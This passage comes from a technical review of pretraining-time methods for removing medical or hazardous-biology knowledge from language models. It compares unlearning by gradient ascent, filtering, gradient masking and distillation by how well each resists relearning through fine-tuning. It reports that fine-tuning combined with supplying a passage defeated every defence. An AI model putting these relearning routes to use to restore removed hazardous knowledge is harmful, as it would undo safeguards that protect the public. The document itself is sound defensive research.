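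For illustration, suppose both averages keep 95 per cent of their old value, the ordinary gradient on some weight is 1, and the medical gradient is 10. The table shows the size of each objective's update to that weight before multiplying by the learning rate and the suppression strength.

| Statistics | Medical push in the suppression step | Ordinary push in the next update | Medical push in the next update |
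|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only second moments shared | 4.1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Everything shared | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the objectives share only their second moments, the shared estimate v mostly reflects the small ordinary gradients when a suppression step arrives, so the step is four times too large. The medical gradient then raises v, which shrinks the ordinary updates that should repair the damage to less than half their normal size. Glarou and Jaggi tested this setup at 113 million parameters and found that it severely degraded general performance.

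If the objectives share everything, the suppression step is weak, but the medical gradient stays in the momentum, so each later update includes some ascent. Over the next 50 updates, this ascent adds up to a push of about 5. A separate suppression step at a strength of 2, which the 113-million-parameter runs used, gives a push of 2. Sharing can therefore make the ascent much stronger even if its nominal strength stays the same.

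This happens only if medical gradients are larger than ordinary ones. Glarou and Jaggi don't report gradient sizes, but Zhong and colleagues found in *DualOptim* that an image classifier trained without adaptive step sizes had much larger and more variable gradients for forgetting than for retaining. The same thing could happen in the Muon runs, because they still use AdamW for the embedding and normalisation weights.

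The example doesn't explain why sharing hurt biology more than medicine in all three models. One possible reason is that the biology test uses abstracts, which contain more technical terms per sentence than the articles in the medical test.

*DualOptim+* is a compromise between sharing gradient averages across objectives and keeping them separate. It keeps one average of all the gradients and, for each objective, a separate average of how that objective's gradients differ from the shared average. Zhong and colleagues tested it on finished models, so its value during pretraining is unknown.

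### When to start

Glarou and Jaggi started suppression either at the first update or after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. They applied it every 50, 40 or 20 updates respectively, to keep the number of suppression steps the same, and lowered its strength for later starts to keep general loss roughly equal. The loss figures below are increases over the unfiltered model, and the last column is relative to filtering alone.

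| Parameters | Start | Strength | General loss | General questions | Biology questions | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 3.05× |
| 113 million | 20% | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 3.01× |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.18 | 3.67× |
| 224 million | 0% | 5 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 4.07× |
| 224 million | 20% | 4.2 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.72 | 6.11× |
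| 224 million | 60% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 6.78× |
| 521 million | 0% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 13.53× |
| 521 million | 60% | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.02 | 16.01× |

Starting at 60 per cent gave the most resistance at every size, but also did the most damage to biology. At 521 million parameters, the early start kept about 85 per cent of the late start's resistance and did clearly less damage to biology.

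Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow. The biology results support this, since the extra harm from a late start rises from 0.17 in the smallest model to 0.23 and then 0.32. The resistance results are less clear because they show no trend with size. The early start kept 83 per cent of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60 per cent in the middle one and 85 per cent in the largest of the three. The trade-off curves for late starts are better evidence, because the early-start run approached them only at 521 million parameters.

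For the 224-million-parameter model, starting unlearning 20 per cent of the way through training looks like the best choice, because it gave 90 per cent of the late start's resistance and did no more damage than starting immediately. The table has no such run for the 521-million-parameter model, where it would have been most informative.

Later starts also use a shorter interval, which might have caused the difference. As a control, Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression to the smallest model every 20 updates from the beginning. At about the same general loss, undoing this took 2.77 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering, compared with 3.67 times for the late start, so the shorter interval alone doesn't explain the advantage. But the control took two and a half times as many steps and therefore used a strength of only 2.2, which made its suppression near the end of training weaker than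 the late-start model's.

Two explanations remain. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that medical features are not yet distinct early in training, and add that larger networks may separate them sooner. The other explanation is recency, since ordinary training has a long time to undo the effects of an early suppression step and hardly any time to undo those of a late one.

The learning-rate schedule gives some support to the recency explanation. The rate is well below its peak by 60 per cent of training, so the late-start steps are much smaller. If we sum strength times learning rate over all the suppression steps, the late start's total is about a third of the early start's in the smallest model and about a quarter at 521 million parameters. Each unit of late suppression therefore raises both general loss and resistance more than a unit of early suppression, as one would expect if less of its effect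 wears off. Better-separated features might still explain why resistance rises faster than general loss. A run that started suppression early and then stopped it could help to separate the two explanations, but the ablations don't include one.

The three start times come from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different kind of safety training. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe text only and added material about harm after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. This material included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing dangerous requests. In some runs they also inserted a warning tag into harmful text.

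With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the least likely to continue harmful prompts. After further training on school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken safety training, the 20 per cent start did best. Starting immediately worked better with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag. Starting immediately also made harmful and safe text easier to distinguish using the model's internal activations, especially when the data included the tag.

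Glarou and Jaggi cite this work as evidence that earlier introduction generally improves robustness to fine-tuning. Its results are more mixed, and under ordinary sampling they look more like the 224-million-parameter results above. Sam and colleagues also propose a similar explanation, that a model may need some general competence before safety training can be effective.

The similarity is limited because Sam and colleagues added useful text rather than training against anything. Models that started earlier saw more of this text, which may be why an early start did no visible harm. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was 37.2 per cent for the immediate start, 36.7 for the 20 per cent start and 35.6 for the 60 per cent start. Sam and colleagues also fine-tuned on harmless data, whereas the medical experiments fine-tune on the forbidden subject itself.

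Filtering works better when it starts early. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that waiting until 40 per cent of the way through training to start ignoring the loss on medical tokens makes the method about ten times less effective, measured by how much training compute the filtered model appears to have lost on medicine. This is consistent with the suppression results. A model learns medicine normally until filtering starts, but delaying suppression didn't expose the model to more medical text, because Glarou and Jaggi filtered the corpus from the first update in every run in the table.

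### Suppressing without filtering

Glarou and Jaggi also trained the smallest model on the unfiltered corpus while suppressing medicine. This made medical knowledge harder to restore, but the same method on a filtered corpus made it much harder to restore for the same general loss. They showed this comparison only in a plot, not in a table. In both cases, suppression started 60 per cent of the way through training, with a step every 20 updates.

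The unfiltered corpus is a problem because it still contains the documents used for suppression. They make up 5 per cent of its tokens, so in 20 ordinary updates the model trains on about one batch's worth of them. A single suppression step then applies gradient ascent at 3.3 to 7.8 times the learning rate. If both gradients were the same size, the ascent would have the larger effect, but part of it would only cancel what the model had just learned.

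The suppression documents also include only about half of the medical text. The rest makes up about 4.4 per cent of the corpus and adds another 0.9 of a batch of medical training per cycle. Suppression counteracts this training only to the extent that its effect spreads to medical documents it wasn't applied to. Filtering reduces this training to about 0.02 of a batch per cycle.

The unfiltered runs used strengths from 3.3 to 7.8, compared with 2.5 to 6 on the filtered corpus. Stronger steps disturb more of the features that medicine shares with other subjects, which is consistent with the unfiltered runs' worse trade-off.

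Glarou and Jaggi expect filtering to matter more in larger models, which may have room to keep medical knowledge despite the suppression. For example, a large network might learn to predict badly on pages that look like the suppression documents and keep what it learned from the other medical pages. They made their only comparison at 113 million parameters, so this remains a conjecture.

### Whole documents or single tokens

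A developer can apply ascent only to the tokens in the suppression documents that a classifier marks as medical, rather than to every token. Glarou and Jaggi tried two masks, one that kept about 73 per cent of the tokens and a stricter one that kept the 20 per cent with the highest medical scores. The table gives the results of the two masks as ranges. Harm to biology is the increase in loss on bioRxiv abstracts divided by the increase on PubMed, so a lower value means more selective suppression.

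| 113 million parameters | Harm to biology ÷ harm to medicine | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, medical tokens only | 1.04 to 1.12 | 2.43× to 2.94× |
| Muon, whole documents | 1.11 | 3.05× |
| AdamW, medical tokens only | 1.01 to 1.03 | 1.81× to 1.96× |
| AdamW, whole documents | 1.08 | 2.00× |

Masking slightly reduced the harm to biology relative to medicine, though one of the two masks made no difference with Muon. Even the most selective run raised the loss on biology as much as on medicine. Resistance also fell only slightly. With Muon, the gap between 2.43 and 3.05 is about two fine-tuning steps. For a given optimiser, general loss was almost the same in every suppressed run.

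General loss is similar even though the masks exempt many harmless words. Both optimisers rescale gradients, so leaving tokens out changes the direction of a suppression step more than its length. The shared-context calculation also suggested that ordinary training largely offsets the suppression of words that are equally common in medical and other text.

Glarou and Jaggi suspect that the lower resistance partly reflects errors in the masks. The measure, tokens to parity, may also be biased towards whole documents because it depends on a model's loss on every word of a PubMed article, including the ordinary ones. A model that has become worse at the standard phrasing of medical prose needs more tokens to reach parity, even if it retains at least as much medical knowledge as one trained with a mask.

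Masks could become more useful if the suppression documents were drawn from a wider set. The documents used here are mostly medical, so they contain little harmless text to protect. Rathi and Radford found that only half of the tokens were medical in the wider set of documents that their classifier flagged. A developer who wanted to suppress more of the subject would have to use such mixed documents and, without a mask, would train against much more harmless text.

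### When the classifier is wrong

The model learns medicine from medical text that the classifier misses, and it can be trained against harmless text that the classifier flags by mistake. Glarou and Jaggi argue that both errors matter, but they didn't vary the classifier's quality to measure the effect of either.

The wider cut used on the corpus left 1 per cent of medical documents in place, whereas the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15 per cent. Even in the narrow cut used for suppression, 6 per cent of the documents were not medical. A classifier is most likely to confuse medicine with related fields, such as veterinary science or molecular biology, so these false positives probably add to the harm to biology.

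The 6 per cent is an estimate because it relies on a language model's labels. On 300 documents that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Some of the supposed errors may therefore be correct decisions, and the estimate may miss some real errors.

A document can also score highly without being a good negative example. The top 5 per cent might, for instance, be mostly pages about common diseases, with little on medical genetics. The effects on PubMed and on exam questions show that suppression spreads beyond the documents it uses, but it may not cover every part of medicine equally.

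Rathi and Radford tested label errors, but only for filtering. They took a token classifier with an error rate of 11 per cent and randomly flipped some of its labels before training models of up to 521 million parameters. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels raises the error rate to about 19 per cent. They found that small increases made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were already poor. A weak classifier could still work if it removed more text, though this somewhat lowered performance on every subject.

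That remedy is riskier for suppression, because selecting suppression documents more broadly would train the model against more of the useful text. Random flips also spread errors evenly over the corpus, while a real classifier's errors would fall mainly on subjects closest to the target.

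## Is training against data better than leaving it out?

Suppression seems to make knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does, but nobody has shown that it can replace filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the medical documents first in all their main runs, and suppression worked much less well on an unfiltered corpus. Developers therefore have to choose between adding suppression to a filter and building a better filter.

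EleutherAI has also tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the largest suppressed model, and trained them on 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as many. Gradient masking and distillation after unlearning are meant to match filtering when the labels are unreliable or the model already exists.

### What happens to the unwanted text

EleutherAI wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of its models. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the total. In one version of the last 50 billion tokens, a small classifier checked the flagged documents before any were removed, which roughly halved the number removed.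 The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

Token filtering needs a label for every token. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford got these labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They chose 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one at all and was next to a medical token. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to all of "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the corpus.

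Gradient routing keeps the text in training but confines what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target domain, and treats text according to its label:

- On text labelled as target-domain, only the reserved parameters change.
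- On text labelled as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, all the parameters train as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Earlier gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorted the updates to other parameters. Masking the parameter gradients directly avoids this distortion.

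*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image generation, using a detachable branch for unsafe concepts. In tests on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, the model drew permitted subjects at least as accurately as a model trained only on safe images, and almost never drew the forbidden ones.

Distillation starts from a finished model that has already gone through unlearning. Training a completely new student takes a lot of compute, so *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also proposes a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

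θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is a fresh network. The student then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers 95 per cent of its retained performance, or has gone through the training data once. The damage is meant to destroy the hidden structure behind the unwanted capability, and the copying restores only the behaviour.

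Roger and the team disagreed in the 2025 thread about whether distilling from an unlearned model does more than distilling from the original model on filtered text. The paper's main experiments don't settle this, because they compare the unlearned model's students with models pretrained on filtered data, not with students of the original model trained on filtered text.

### How much the model still knows

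Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which they read off the plot of loss against compute described earlier. Both axes of that plot are logarithmic, and the slowdown is

compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of compute and 3.0 with 100 units, while a filtered model trained with 100 units reaches only 3.5. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the straight line between the two unfiltered points reaches a loss of 3.5 at about 8.5 units. The slowdown is 100 divided by 8.5, or about 12.

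For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold when the researchers hid the medical tokens. They kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore leaves the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so unless the curve includes a 13-million-parameter model that the paper also lists, the 7,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating below the smallest model, which would make it much less certain.

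Loss also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because the method acts directly on the tokens used to calculate the loss. Rathi and Radford therefore turned their largest models into simple chatbots and asked them common health questions. Another AI model judged the token-filtered model's answers to be about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

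EleutherAI tested the models with questions from WMDP, a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. When the models scored each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They did better when they could see all the options, but some of that improvement may come from guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original questions, and the unfiltered model was trained only until it reached 50 per cent. To reduce this problem, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

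### What it costs in general ability

EleutherAI found no decline in its filtered models' unrelated abilities, as measured by MMLU without its biology topics and by tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so their training included more retained text. Accuracy on these tests can also miss small changes, so it might not have revealed an increase in loss of 0.03, like the one suppression caused in the largest medical model.

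Token filtering keeps more useful text than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models after filtering out 3 to 50 per cent of the tokens. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

Gradient masking harms general performance more than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues tested both methods for removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Filtering slightly lowered the loss on general subjects, because the model spent more of its training on them. Masking slightly raised it, which was equivalent to cutting the unfiltered model's training compute by 5 to 6 per cent. For suppression combined with filtering, the Hoffmann formula used earlier gives an equivalent cut of roughly 7 per cent for the largest medical model and 20 per cent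 for the one with 521 million parameters, also relative to an unfiltered model. These figures are rough and come from a different corpus, but they don't suggest that suppression harms general performance less than masking.

How much compute UNDO needs depends on whether the developer already has a model. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using a reported 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. But that ratio counts training steps, and in each step the teacher model also makes predictions. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the compute per step, so the range may be closer to 80 to 107 per cent. Neither range includes pretraining the original model. UNDO might save some compute for a developer who would otherwise have to retrain, but a developer starting from nothing would use less by filtering.

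There is also less evidence for UNDO on realistic tasks. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between removing the knowledge and keeping general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since the distillation used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

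### When the labels are wrong

Gradient masking has its clearest advantage when a classifier misses some of the target-domain text. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the masked model did, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens.

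With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. The leakage was therefore below 1 per cent. With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

A likely reason is that the labelled text builds up Spanish features in the reserved parameters early on. Unlabelled Spanish then activates those features, so most of its gradient goes to the reserved parameters too. The gradient sizes fit this account, since Spanish text changed the reserved parameters proportionally more than the others, even without masking. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But masking still harmed the model's English. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the final masked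 model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been four fifths of the way through training.

The Wikipedia experiment is a better guide to dangerous knowledge than the language experiment, because languages are easy to tell apart. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Before comparing the models, the researchers fitted a correction to the logits so that they would not mistake very low probabilities on biological words for a lack of knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi report losses without this correction, so their high medical losses before fine-tuning may partly reflect low probabilities on medical words rather than missing knowledge.

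The classifier for token filtering can be trained on rough labels. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on whole-document or sentence labels filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. They also found that a large token classifier trained on the output of a small, weak one became more accurate than the small one, but a document classifier trained this way became less accurate. However, errors in the final labels still weaken the filter, as the label-flipping experiment showed.

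UNDO avoids most of the labelling, because the unlearning step needs examples equal to only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. This saves little compute when a good classifier exists, since EleutherAI could classify its flagged documents with less than 1 per cent of the training compute. It matters more for subjects that nobody can classify reliably.

False positives probably do the most harm with suppression, although nobody has measured this. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of EleutherAI's filter at 44 per cent when it catches 98 per cent of the hazardous text, so more than half of what it removes is harmless and would be a poor choice of text to train a model against. A developer who wanted to add suppression would need a second, much narrower selection, as in the medical experiments.

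### Resistance to relearning

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and reports that the filtered ones resisted the training throughout. Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed medical model reached parity after about 2 million tokens, and their filtered model after only 0.10 million. The two studies measure different things, so the gap between 305 million and 2 million tokens doesn't show that filtering is about 150 times stronger than suppression. Their results for filtering alone differ by a factor of 3,000.

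The studies differ in subject and model size, but their criteria for relearning probably matter most. EleutherAI judged relearning by accuracy on questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how long a model took to predict PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. At that point, their smaller filtered models were no better at medical questions than before the attack, so by EleutherAI's standard they might have counted as resistant too. EleutherAI also used one learning rate for its attacks, whereas Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest rate for each model.

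The Wikipedia experiment shows how much the test text matters, even when models are judged by loss. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the results.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
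| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

In the Wikipedia test, the attacker needed about 700 times as many tokens to undo filtering as in the medical experiment with a model of similar size. The unfiltered Wikipedia model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of text, so the attacker had to make up for most of that training. In the medical experiment, no model had trained on PubMed, and a little training on the style of journal articles was enough. To improve on strict filtering 20-fold in the Wikipedia test, a method would have to withstand training on 1.8 billion biology tokens, or about 13 passes through all the biology articles. The 20-fold advantage of suppression may therefore depend heavily on a test in which filtering alone failed after very little training.

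Gradient masking only matched filtering here. The masked model relearned more slowly than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, though some of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When relearning started from a less-trained, weakly filtered model with the same general loss, the two relearning curves eventually converged.

Several teams measured relearning relative to their own document filter, which allows a rough comparison.

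| Method | Study | Parameters | Fine-tuning needed, relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering, loss set to zero | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 2× |
| Token filtering, tokens hidden | Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 9× |
| Token filtering, tokens hidden | Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 2× |
| Gradient masking | Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 1.0× to 1.1× |
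| Suppression after document filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 20× |

The two results for hidden tokens differ by a factor of four. Differences in model size and in the document filters may each explain part of this. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance the two kinds of error, while Glarou and Jaggi made a broader cut, removing the highest-ranked documents, up to 20 per cent of the corpus. A document filter that lets more medical text through makes token filtering look better by comparison. So the 9 and the 20 in the table don't show that suppression is about twice as good.

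Hiding the tokens worked much better than only setting their loss to zero. Rathi and Radford had suggested that this is because a model that still reads medical words as context can form useful representations of them. The same may apply to suppression, since the model has to read medical documents to train against them. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that the suppression outweighs any such learning, at least on PubMed.

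### Adding something to filtering

EleutherAI also tried to improve on filtering by giving the model something to learn in place of the removed text. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they found no compelling evidence that it improved on filtering alone. The filtered models often scored higher on hazardous questions after this training, and the researchers suspect that the false papers made them familiar enough with biology to guess better. Gradient ascent avoids that problem because it never trains the model to imitate the text.

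Even thorough filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous information it is given. When EleutherAI gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, they did well on hazardous questions. Circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, prevented this. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, though an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage defeated every defence. A suppressed model predicts medical text so badly that it might also be poor at using a medical passage, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test this.

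A filtered model can also learn how to respond to questions it can't answer, without pretraining against the target domain. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model pretrained with medical tokens hidden refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

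For a developer with a good classifier, filtering is the better-supported first step, and token filtering is worth trying before suppression because it protects neighbouring subjects better than document filtering does. Only Glarou and Jaggi have directly compared suppression with token filtering. Suppression resisted fine-tuning far longer on PubMed, but had no visible advantage on medical questions after long fine-tuning. They left combining the two methods, and comparing suppression with gradient masking, to future work. The combination is promising because document filtering leaves medical passages in otherwise harmless pages. Hiding those passages with token filtering would stop ordinary training from teaching the medicine that suppression is meant to keep out.
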